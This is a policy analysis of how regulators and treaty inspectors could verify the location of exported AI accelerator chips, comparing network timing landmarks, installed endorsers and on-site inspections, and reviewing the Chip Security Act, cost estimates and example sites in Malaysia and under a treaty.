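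### Cloud sites and strict firewalls

An ordinary cloud site already has the connection it needs. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, for example, uses it to report to a cloud service. For remote timing, the owner would also have to let the landmarks' messages through the firewall. The later IAPS outline says the owner needs the address of at least one landmark, and that having several protects against outages.

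A bank or an AI company that doesn't let its accelerators communicate with anything outside could still set up a single gateway for verification, which would let a nonce in and a signed reply out and block everything else. In the IAPS outline, the chip opens only the first connection. A cautious owner would probably want the chip to open every connection, so that the firewall never has to accept one from outside.

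### Timing through a gateway

A gateway can forward a landmark's message to the chip or answer it itself. Many corporate gateways come close to answering it themselves, because they end the outside connection, inspect the traffic and open a separate connection to the machine inside.

Suppose a company has chips in Jakarta but sends all their outside traffic through a gateway in Singapore, about 900 km away. If a landmark in Singapore times the connection and the gateway responds within 1 millisecond, the gateway must be within 150 km of the landmark, but the chips could be anywhere. If the landmark instead sends a nonce and times the chip's signed reply, the reply takes at least 6 milliseconds, and the resulting distance bound applies to the chip.

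A gateway that only forwards messages keeps the bound valid but can make it too loose to be useful. Suppose the landmark is also in Jakarta. The nonce travels to Singapore and back to reach the chip, and the signature returns the same way. The full trip covers about 3,600 km of fibre and takes 18 milliseconds, which gives a disc with a radius of 2,700 km. Adding the chip's signing time extends the disc to the Chinese island of Hainan, even though the chip and the landmark are in the same city. The owner could fix this by giving verification traffic its own exit in Jakarta, but would then have to secure a second gateway.

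None of this matters in a chain where the gateway is the endorser, because there the landmarks are supposed to locate the gateway.

### Collecting evidence offline

An air-gapped site has no connection to outside networks, so landmarks cannot time responses from chips inside it. A visiting auditor can still work there, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund identifies periodic on-site audits as the Chip Security Act's option for such sites. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors with access to a data centre could immediately start counting chips and setting up cameras.

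An installed endorser could keep checking the chips between visits and hand over its records later. There seems to be no published design for this with AI chips, but it might work as follows:

1. An inspector visits and gives the endorser a fresh random number from the verifier, which becomes the first entry in a log.
2. Every hour, the endorser sends each chip a new nonce, checks the signed reply and records the result. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so a later change to any entry would break the sequence.
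3. At the next visit, the endorser signs the log, and the inspector takes a copy to the verifier.

The verifier's random number proves that the endorser made the log after the first visit, and the inspector's copy proves that the log existed by the second visit. The verifier has to trust the endorser's clock for the time of any entry in between, so an owner who had broken into the endorser could write a month's worth of false entries in a few hours.

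The main drawback of an offline endorser is delayed detection. With monthly visits, an owner who removes a chip the day after an inspection has about four weeks before anyone outside finds out, whereas a connected endorser would report the missing chip within minutes. The offline log would still record when the chip stopped responding, which could help investigators match it to a shipment. It would not show whether the owner had moved the endorser and all the chips together and returned them before the next visit.

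A one-way link, which lets data out but not in, would allow hourly reports. The verifier still couldn't send a nonce, and landmarks couldn't measure round-trip times. Many owners of air-gapped sites also want, above all, to stop data from leaving, though they might accept a short report that staff can read before releasing it.

### Chips in boxes

A chip without power can't send a signed reply under any of the designs, so chips in storage or transit need a different kind of check. Avellar and Grunewald describe return requests, which need no network and work equally well for boxed and installed chips. They suggest that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could lend owners replacements from a reserve stock while it examines their chips.

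The IAPS outline would require owners to report events such as resale or decommissioning. A deadline for a new chip's first reply, as suggested for the Super Micro case, would limit how long an owner could claim the chip was still in its box. But data centres also keep spare accelerators on shelves, sometimes for long periods. The owner could put each spare in a test server every few months so that it can sign a challenge.

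### When a chip stops answering

IAPS's 2024 report lists chips that have stopped reporting among those that regulators should regard as suspicious. A chip may stop reporting because it is on its way to another country, but a lack of reports is weak evidence on its own. It has many innocent causes, such as the chip being switched off, broken or disconnected.

At the annual replacement rate of 0.45% that Avellar and Grunewald cite, roughly 4,500 out of 1 million chips would break down and permanently stop responding each year, or about 12 a day. That rate is based on only about five replacements a year at one supercomputing centre, so the rate at commercial data centres could be quite different.

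The cheapest response to a silent chip is a grace period. If the verifier ignores any silence shorter than a week, most power cuts, network faults and routine repairs will be over before they cause a false alarm. Long building work will still cause false alarms, and so will every broken chip, because it never responds again. The grace period also gives a smuggler a week's head start.

The verifier could then ask the owner for an explanation. Asking costs little, but a smuggler can also claim that a chip broke. Comparing reported failures with the normal rate helps at large sites. An owner with 20,000 chips would expect about 90 failures a year, give or take 10, so an extra 100 failures would stand out, but an extra 20 could be bad luck. An owner with 200 chips would expect about one failure and has roughly a 6% chance of three or more, so a small owner could pass off a couple of diverted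 chips as broken. Large honest owners would also sometimes fail this test, for example if they received a faulty batch.

A visit can resolve the case if the inspector finds the chip, but visiting every chip that stops responding would be far too expensive. At about $3,000 per inspection, the figure implied by Grunewald's proposal for private auditors, 4,500 visits would cost $13.5 million a year. That is also three times the number of checks BIS carried out annually for all controlled goods in 2022 and 2023. Visits make more sense when a large group of chips stops responding without explanation, or when one owner's reported failures are well above the normal rate.

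The chip could also respond by limiting its own operation, as in the flexHEG proposal. IAPS notes that this would require a reliable clock on the chip, and in a later outline it proposes waiting until the system's accuracy and security have been thoroughly validated. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to locate chips through 5G mobile networks, builds enforcement into an added chip. Automatic enforcement saves a visit, but a false alarm could stop an honest owner's work, so any network outage longer than the grace period would be very costly.

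### Where the landmarks have to be

The 2024 IAPS report proposes several landmarks each for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, where most sites are far from restricted countries. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, according to the report, one landmark would probably cover only a major city or subregion. The report counts a place as covered if the nearest restricted territory is farther away than the distance bound.

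That is difficult near a border. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from Kaliningrad. To rule out Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdansk would need a signed reply within 1 millisecond if signals are assumed to travel at fibre speed, or 0.67 milliseconds if they are assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Seoul and Qingdao are about 600 km apart, which allows 6 or 4 milliseconds under the same two assumptions, but North Korea is much closer to Seoul. The later outline recommends especially dense coverage around Taiwan and South Korea.

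Internet traffic between two nearby places may still take a long route. According to the outline, internet providers in less developed regions may send domestic traffic out of the country and back. Some data centres also use a private long-distance network that adds delay. IAPS therefore recommends landmarks with direct links to the internet providers that chip owners use. Two neighbouring data centres with different providers might need different landmarks, which would increase the total number needed.

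Adding more landmarks does not solve the problem of private fast lines. In 2024 IAPS estimated that leasing spare fibre between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. That is expensive for one chip, but spread over 1,000 chips it is at most $117 per chip per month, which is small compared with a chip's purchase price of around $50,000.

### Overload attacks and other channels

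An attacker could also flood landmarks with traffic so that chips can't reach them. IAPS argues that a large network spread over several providers would be extremely expensive to overload, and that repeated checks help because most such attacks last only hours. But to hide one site, an attacker only needs to overload the few landmarks close enough to verify it. Where a single landmark covers a whole city, as in the 2024 plan, one successful attack would leave every chip there unverified.

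A second landmark would also help with ordinary faults. A landmark that works 99% of the time is down for about 88 hours a year, while two such landmarks with independent faults are down together for less than an hour. A verifier should record when its own landmarks were unavailable, so that it does not mistake their failure for the chips failing to respond.

Satellite links could avoid poor routes on the ground. In a footnote, IAPS raises the idea of timing signals sent through dedicated dishes at data centres, but says it knows of no real system that does this. A satellite might send a nonce to the dish and time the chip's signed reply. This would be harder to fake than a GPS position, because relaying the exchange to a distant chip would add delay.

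The measurement might not be precise. If a satellite is directly overhead at 550 km and 0.1 milliseconds of the round trip is unexplained, the chip could be up to 565 km from the satellite, which puts it anywhere within about 130 km of the point on the ground directly below the satellite. Readings from several satellite positions would narrow this area. For sites near borders, the later IAPS outline suggests adding authenticated Galileo signals, which owners could receive by installing antennas.

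PowerCATS, the closest predecessor of *5G CATS*, used the power line instead of a mobile network. Noise and routing on the grid affect the timing.

### What landmarks cost

The published estimates for landmarks differ by at least a factor of ten. The table compares them with the estimates for inspections from the previous section.

| System | Estimated cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks (IAPS, 2024) | Under $1 million in total for several years | Several dozen servers at most |
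| Landmarks (IAPS, reported by Transformer in 2025) | $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year | 100 to 500 servers |
| Return requests (CNAS, 2023) | About $11 million to $12 million a year | 500 to 5,000 checks a year |
| Private auditors (Grunewald) | $2.5 million a year | 1 million chips |
| Installed endorsers | Apparently no published estimate | |

IAPS estimated in 2024 that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year in data-centre fees and maintenance. At those rates, 36 servers would cost $270,000 to $810,000 over three years, including setup. IAPS called its calculations extremely tentative.

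The later estimate, which Transformer attributes to IAPS, is 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. That is roughly 3 to 14 times as many servers as in the 36-server example, each at 4 to 12 times the annual price. The larger number may reflect a plan to put landmarks near major data centres around the world, instead of just enough to rule out restricted countries. Transformer does not break down the $25,000, which could include staff and security costs that the 2024 figure leaves out. It says using existing cloud servers, like those in the H100 demonstration, could save money.

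Avellar and Grunewald use the same annual range and add under $1 million for developing the firmware. They cite the 2024 report for these costs, but the report's $1 million was for the whole system, and it gives no annual figure of this size. The two later accounts therefore probably reflect a single estimate.

In September 2026, CSET concluded that location verification was possible at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions about cost and detection. CSET's Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner in an interview that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than remote timing in any scenario.

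Scale is probably a large part of the reason. A landmark network that costs $12.5 million a year costs $12.50 per chip if it covers 1 million chips, but $1.25 if it covers 10 million. Grunewald's auditors would cost $2.50 per chip in both cases. For 1 million chips, they would cost no more than the cheapest landmark network in the later estimate, but they would examine only a sample, while the landmarks would check every connected chip. Inspections would still be needed despite CSET's result, because timing can't detect chips at an air-gapped site or in a warehouse.

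The landmark estimates also seem to leave out the cost of investigating alarms. In the earlier example of 500 sites, five of them diverting chips, a 2% false-alarm rate would flag about ten honest sites in each round. If the verifier checked weekly and sent an inspector every time, it would make about 515 unnecessary visits a year, at a cost of $1.5 million. Sending inspectors only when suspicious readings persist would reduce this cost considerably.

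Owners would also have costs, such as changing firewalls, securing gateways and answering questions about chips that don't respond. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry groups called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "burdensome", according to Transformer, and asked for a review of technical feasibility first. There seems to be no public estimate of what owners would pay.

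### What an installed endorser might cost

The cost of an installed endorser can only be illustrated roughly. If each device costs $20,000, the invented price used earlier, and covers 1,000 chips, one million chips would need 1,000 devices. These would cost $20 million, or $4 million a year if they last five years. Installation visits to 500 sites would add $1.5 million once, and annual inspections would add another $1.5 million a year. Devices and inspections together would cost about $5.5 million a year, which is within the range given later for landmarks, but this total depends heavily on the device price. At $100,000 per device, it would be $21.5 million a year.

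A hybrid chain would need both the devices and the landmarks. An air-gapped site could do without landmarks, but someone would have to collect its logs. At $3,000 a visit, monthly collection would cost $36,000 a year per site. Quarterly collection would cost $12,000, but a missing chip could go unnoticed for three months.

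## Which design suits commercial deployments, and which suits security-critical ones?

The best design depends on how much harm a wrong result would do and who might try to cause one. An export office might accept that a missing chip can go unnoticed for three months, but a state that has limited its own AI development because a rival promised to do the same probably would not.

In commercial deployments, most buyers are honest, and the regulator wants leads on diverted chips. A smuggler gains some computing power if the regulator misses a diverted installation, and an official has to make enquiries and perhaps send an inspector if it flags an honest one. The smuggler is usually a reseller or shell company, which will stop when cheating costs more than it earns.

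In security-critical deployments, the opponent may be a state with its own laboratories and no need to make a profit. Wrongly clearing a site could let that state pull ahead while the other state keeps to their agreement, and a wrong accusation could end the agreement. A site can also be security-critical because it is too sensitive to connect to a network, even if nobody suspects its owner.

At the invented error rates used earlier, remote timing flags 268 of 10,000 installations, of which 70 have diverted their chips. An export office would probably welcome leads that are right about a quarter of the time, but a government that accused a rival on the same basis would usually be wrong.

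### What the Chip Security Act would require

Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton leads a companion bill, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga proposed an amendment to add the Act to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The final bill may differ in detail from his amendment.

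Under the amendment, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips that companies export or move between or within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". Those destinations are countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others the department adds. The rule would cover data-centre accelerators and computers containing them, but not ordinary processors or network switches.

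An exporter would therefore only have to show that a chip is outside certain countries, not which country it is in. The amendment permits several ways of doing this.

| Permitted method | Closest design | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories on site | Co-located (visit) | They take place at the buyer's approved destination |
| Periodic company statements that all chips are accounted for | None, since the verifier relies on the company's word | The company has its headquarters in the United States, is a subsidiary of one that does, or satisfies Commerce that it is reliable |
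| Pings from a trusted landmark | Network-based | The chip uses secure software or firmware |
| Any other method or combination | Hybrid, or co-located (installed) | Commerce decides that it shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip |

The "attestations" in the amendment are statements made by a company, not by a chip. Commerce would also have to be satisfied that the company keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. A large American cloud provider could probably meet that condition at its own data centre in Johor. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company whose chips Nvidia could not fully account for, could have used this option only if Commerce had judged it reliable.

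The Commerce Department could satisfy the Act without using response times to verify location. It could also vary the requirements by region and company, such as pings in Southeast Asia and company statements in London.

The amendment does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware, or anything that might hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch. The flexHEG enclosure and a dedicated reply circuit both need new hardware, so neither is likely to result from the Act soon. The wording limits only what Commerce must do, and does not clearly forbid it from requiring these measures.

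Two less prominent provisions could matter as much as the choice of method. Commerce could require companies to report where each chip is and who uses it, and keep a record of the answers, which would give inspectors the register they currently lack. Commerce could also make companies report every case in which a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, once they have had reasonable time for repairs. These reports would include slow and missing replies, whereas the Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects companies to notify the government only after confirming a diversion.

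If the Act becomes law in December 2026, Commerce would have to recommend methods to Congress within 210 days, propose rules within 270 and finish them by December 2027. It would then review possible improvements by December 2028 and annually for three more years. Each review would have to estimate the cost of defeating the methods at scale. Nobody has published that figure, which largely determines whether smugglers would try. Commerce could take up to two years after a review to require stronger methods, so it might not require improvements from the first review until the end of 2030.

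### Where the Act stands

The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July. Shortly before, lawmakers had moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, which Beijing called a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Senate was the main obstacle until 3 December, when Tim Scott, chair of its Banking Committee, first supported the chip measures (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, quoting Politico).

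The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the text of the annual defence bill agreed by House and Senate negotiators on 8 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act among the measures in the House's final version, and reports that support grew after lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the diversion of chips to China. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House could vote within days. The Senate would then have to pass the same text, and the president would have to sign it. Congress nearly always passes the annual defence bill, so the Act will probably become law, but it had not done so as of 8 December.

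### CSET's assessment

CSET judged the available methods on four criteria. Roughly defined, these were verifiability (whether an outsider can check the result), accuracy (how closely the method locates the chip), security (how hard it is to fake) and repeatability (how easily a regulator can repeat it). CSET concluded that pings and physical inspections were the most feasible methods, and that pings were more robust than other ways of locating a chip remotely and than inventory software, mail-in checks and video inspections.

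It recommends a centralised system of pings, in which one body keeps track of where every chip should be and inspectors follow up leads.

CSET recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) begin with a trial period in which each responsible company uses the method it prefers, rather than impose pings on everyone at once. BIS could then require whichever methods worked best, or continue to let companies choose. The Act's timetable would allow this, because Commerce could permit several methods in its first rule and narrow them after a review.

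A trial like this would show how often honest owners fail a check, which is useful because there are no published figures. It would reveal much less about how often cheats pass, because smugglers are unlikely to volunteer for the strictest method, and a shell company given the choice would presumably prefer an audit it could prepare for. BIS could get some evidence by having a few willing owners move chips to another country without telling the landmark operator, then counting how many moves the landmarks detect.

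CSET expects only moderate benefits from location checks, even if a trial goes well. It thinks they would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that "significant shortcomings" limit their net value and have received too little attention. Some of these are known limits of timing-based checks, such as copied keys and chips that are switched off.

Location checks also cannot detect remote use. A Chinese company that rents accelerators in Malaysia over the internet gets much of the benefit of owning them, and the chips pass every check because they never move. According to Shepardson and Freifeld, the defence bill would separately make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips.

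### Can the industry do it?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said they had never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

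Foster's account is secondhand, and as a sponsor he has an interest in the answer. It is also unclear what Nvidia said it could do. The Act permits audits and company statements as well as pings, so a company without a ping system that would catch a smuggler could still truthfully say it could comply.

Nvidia's own product, Fleet Intelligence, is stronger evidence. The software, once optional and now compulsory for many foreign cloud companies, can indicate which country a chip is in. Newsroom America notes that Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

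Together with the H100 prototype, this makes it hard to defend calling location verification "infeasible" for chips that are switched on and connected. It is still fair to call it "untested" if that means nobody has published a test against an owner who was trying to cheat.

### Cost, security and sales

Industry groups have also called the requirements burdensome. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee version would require 10 more full-time staff at BIS and cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The staffing estimate is within the 6 to 14 staff that Grunewald thinks BIS would need just to supervise private auditors.

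The figure covers the government's costs, so it does not settle the argument about the burden on companies. The Congressional Budget Office does not count what companies would spend to meet the conditions of an export licence, because the law does not treat those conditions as a mandate. No public estimate of that spending exists, although the amendment would require Commerce to analyse the costs before choosing any methods.

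Nvidia's main public objection has been that hackers could exploit any control built into a chip. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, but the reporting software could still have flaws, so the objection has some merit.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, which may make that objection harder to answer. The bill would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, with a check before the chip could connect. Whoever ran that check could stop chips from working, which is close to what both Nvidia and the Chinese government said they opposed.

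Extra checks might also persuade foreign customers to buy from someone else. The amendment would have Commerce compare US chips with foreign ones every year. The department could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and other conditions were met, including a finding that the checks are inconsistent with national security. By contrast, the original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), states that better checks could allow larger shipments to more countries. Either outcome is possible, depending on the buyer. Being checked would help a Malaysian company a good deal if it would otherwise be refused a licence, but not if it can already import chips freely.

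### Is the Act too weak?

Other critics think the Act requires too little. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Act requires audits to be "periodic" but not random, so an owner might have time to prepare. She also thinks the deadlines are far too long. Rehman says she has no legal experience, but the Act's wording supports her reading.

Random audits seem especially important after the Super Micro case, in which smugglers allegedly prepared replica servers for an inspection. The Act would let Commerce require surprise visits but would not oblige it to. The deadlines are upper limits, and Commerce could probably act sooner for Nvidia's newest chips because the company's software is already in use.

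### A cloud site in Malaysia

Suppose a cloud company near Kuala Lumpur has bought 2,000 accelerators for $100 million, and BIS wants to know whether the company resells them to China.

The embargoed territory nearest to Kuala Lumpur is the southern tip of Myanmar, roughly 800 km away. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km away. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives a signed reply within 5 milliseconds, then even with signals travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip is at most 750 km away, which rules out both places. Signals to and from a chip in the same city take well under a millisecond, which leaves several milliseconds for signing and network delays.

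BIS has to trust the chip maker about the device keys and the landmark operator about the times, but it does not have to trust the cloud company. A second landmark in the city, run by a different operator, would protect against one dishonest or faulty landmark. There is no similar protection against a false certificate from the chip maker, but the maker would be taking a large legal risk to help one modest-sized customer.

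**Tampering.** If the company earns $10,000 from each diverted chip, diverting all 2,000 would earn it $20 million. To keep every diverted chip passing its checks, the company would have to copy 2,000 keys. At $50,000 per key, the price used in the earlier example, that would cost $100 million, far more than the company would earn. At $1,000 per key, it would cost $2 million and leave a profit of $18 million. The company breaks even at $10,000 per key, so BIS should care much more about how the real cost compares with that figure than about whether a laboratory has ever copied a key.

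The factory can register the keys, so no inspector has to visit before the chips start work. An inspector would visit only if suspicious readings persisted, or as part of a small programme of random visits. The inspector could ask 59 randomly chosen chips for signed replies, which would give a 95% chance of detecting at least one missing chip if 100 of the 2,000 were missing.

Reporting diverted chips as broken is a minor loophole. At the failure rate used earlier, about nine of the site's chips would fail each year, so the company could probably report five diverted chips this way without attracting attention, but not 50.

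The site is already connected to the internet, so the company only has to let the landmarks' messages through its firewall. BIS would need to set a deadline for each chip's first reply and allow a grace period of perhaps a week for outages.

The network-based design, with visits after persistent alarms, fits this site well. An auditor visiting every six months would leave long gaps between checks. An installed endorser could show that the chips were still together in one building, but that is more than the Act requires, and the company would gain $20 million from breaking that one device. If the site belonged to an American cloud provider, BIS might reasonably accept the provider's own statements and use its landmarks elsewhere.

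### Why a treaty needs people on site

Under a treaty, undeclared chips may matter most. Neither landmarks nor an installed endorser can find them, so inspectors have to look for them.

A large site would be hard to conceal. At 1,200 watts each, 50,000 accelerators use 60 megawatts before cooling, which would probably show up in satellite images or electricity records. If the state spread the same chips over 50 buildings, each building would use only 1.2 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary factory. Inspectors would need the right to enter a suspicious building at short notice. They would also need a reliable count of the chips the state had made or bought, which is one reason Harack and colleagues want both sides to monitor the supply chain.

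Mutual distrust also counts against remote timing. In a treaty between the United States and China, one side would have designed the chip whose key signs every reply. China's questioning of Nvidia over the H20 suggests that the other side might not trust that chip.

Some researchers, such as Cankaya and colleagues, want a system with no chip that both sides have to trust, since a very capable state could hide a weakness in a shared one. Suspicion would do damage even if the chip were sound, because a state could blame the chip for any unwelcome result. If each side brings its own endorser, neither has to trust the other's.

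This also has drawbacks, because the host has to let a rival's equipment into a sensitive building, where it might be used for spying. Two endorsers can also disagree because one is faulty or because one side wants a dispute. Researchers working on flexHEG are more hopeful that states could agree on one well-protected device, which would be simpler to run and could check much more than location. But inspectors could start work long before flexHEG devices were ready. Supporters of the two approaches disagree mostly about whether a state could ever trust a chip it did not make.

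### An air-gapped site under a treaty

Suppose two rival states have agreed to limit AI development. One has declared a site that has 50,000 accelerators in 695 racks of up to 72 each and no connection to outside networks. The other wants to know that the accelerators stay there.

The inspectors know where the building is because they have visited it, and it does not move, so the chips' distance from a landmark hardly matters. The verifier needs to establish that the chips were in the building at the start and that nobody has removed any since.

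So that neither state has to trust the other's devices, each installs its own endorsers and cameras, and the verifier treats the chips as present only if both sets agree. The host could check the visiting state's devices for hidden transmitters by taking some apart. For example, if the visitors bring 20 identical endorsers, the host could dismantle ten at random and install the other ten. If five of the 20 contain a transmitter, the host has a 98% chance of finding at least one. If only one does, the chance is 50%, so the host would also want to shield the room and read every report before it leaves the building.

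A disagreement between the two sets should prompt an inspection rather than an accusation. If each set has a 1% chance of a false alarm per month, and the errors are independent, there is a 21% chance that at least one set raises a false alarm in a given year. Both would raise false alarms in the same month only about once in 10,000 months.

Comparing the costs and profits of tampering, as in the Malaysian example, does not work here, because a state may value hidden computing power far above its market price. The inspectors should assume that the host can copy any device key, and should rely more on seals, cameras and their own examination of the hardware.

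To remove 5,000 chips, the host would have to open about 70 racks. If it has a 95% chance of restoring each seal well enough to fool an inspector, and inspectors examine every seal in the building, its chance of avoiding detection is about 3%. If they examine a random tenth of the seals, that chance rises to about 70%. At five minutes per seal, four inspectors could examine all 695 seals in two working days, so there is little reason to sample.

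The first visit is the hardest because inspectors have to confirm that each rack contains working accelerators before they seal it. Because of the air gap, they can disconnect a rack from everything except power and run a demanding computation on it. A dummy rack that relied on a hidden link to real chips elsewhere would fail this test. If each rack takes an hour, ten inspectors could finish in about nine working days.

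The host could save repairs for a monthly visit by inspectors and lose little computing power. At the same failure rate as before, about 225 accelerators would fail each year, so only about 19 failed chips, or 0.04% of the site, would build up between visits. Commercial failure rates may be several times higher, but the loss would still be small. If the host instead replaced chips as they failed, it would have to open roughly 190 racks a year and inspectors would be resealing racks almost every working day, which could make the arrangement unworkable.

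**Connectivity.** Inspectors would take copies of the endorsers' logs off site after the host had read them, so with monthly visits a chip's removal could go unnoticed for up to a month. States that could not accept this delay could keep a few inspectors at the site permanently. This would cost very little compared with the roughly $2.5 billion spent on the chips, but the host might strongly object to having a rival's officials in the building every day.

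The co-located design, using both inspectors and installed endorsers, is therefore the best choice for this site. It still shows only that the declared chips are in the declared building, so the treaty would need the short-notice inspections and chip counts for everything else.

### When only the connection is the problem

An air-gapped site with a trusted owner, such as an allied defence ministry or an American contractor running a classified cluster abroad, needs far fewer safeguards. Nobody expects such an owner to copy keys or build replicas, so the site doesn't need rival endorsers or sealed racks. A visiting auditor could request signed replies from a random sample of chips once or twice a year, and the owner could send written statements in between, both of which the Chip Security Act permits.

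| Case | Best design | Trade-off that decides it | What would reverse the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud site in Malaysia | Network-based, with visits after persistent alarms | Frequent and cheap checks on every connected chip are worth more than knowing the exact building | If copying a key cost less than a diverted chip earns, or if no landmark could get a fast enough reply, BIS would need regular audits or sealed servers |
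| Air-gapped site with a trusted owner | Co-located (visit) | Keeping the site offline is worth more than early warning | If BIS had reason to suspect the owner, or could not afford to discover a loss months later, it would need an installed endorser |
| Air-gapped site under a treaty | Co-located, with endorsers from both states, seals, cameras and inspectors | Not having to trust the other side's chips is worth the cost and the intrusion | If both states came to trust one protected device and allowed a gateway, a hybrid chain would need fewer visits. If the host refused entry but allowed a connection, remote timing would be a weaker substitute |
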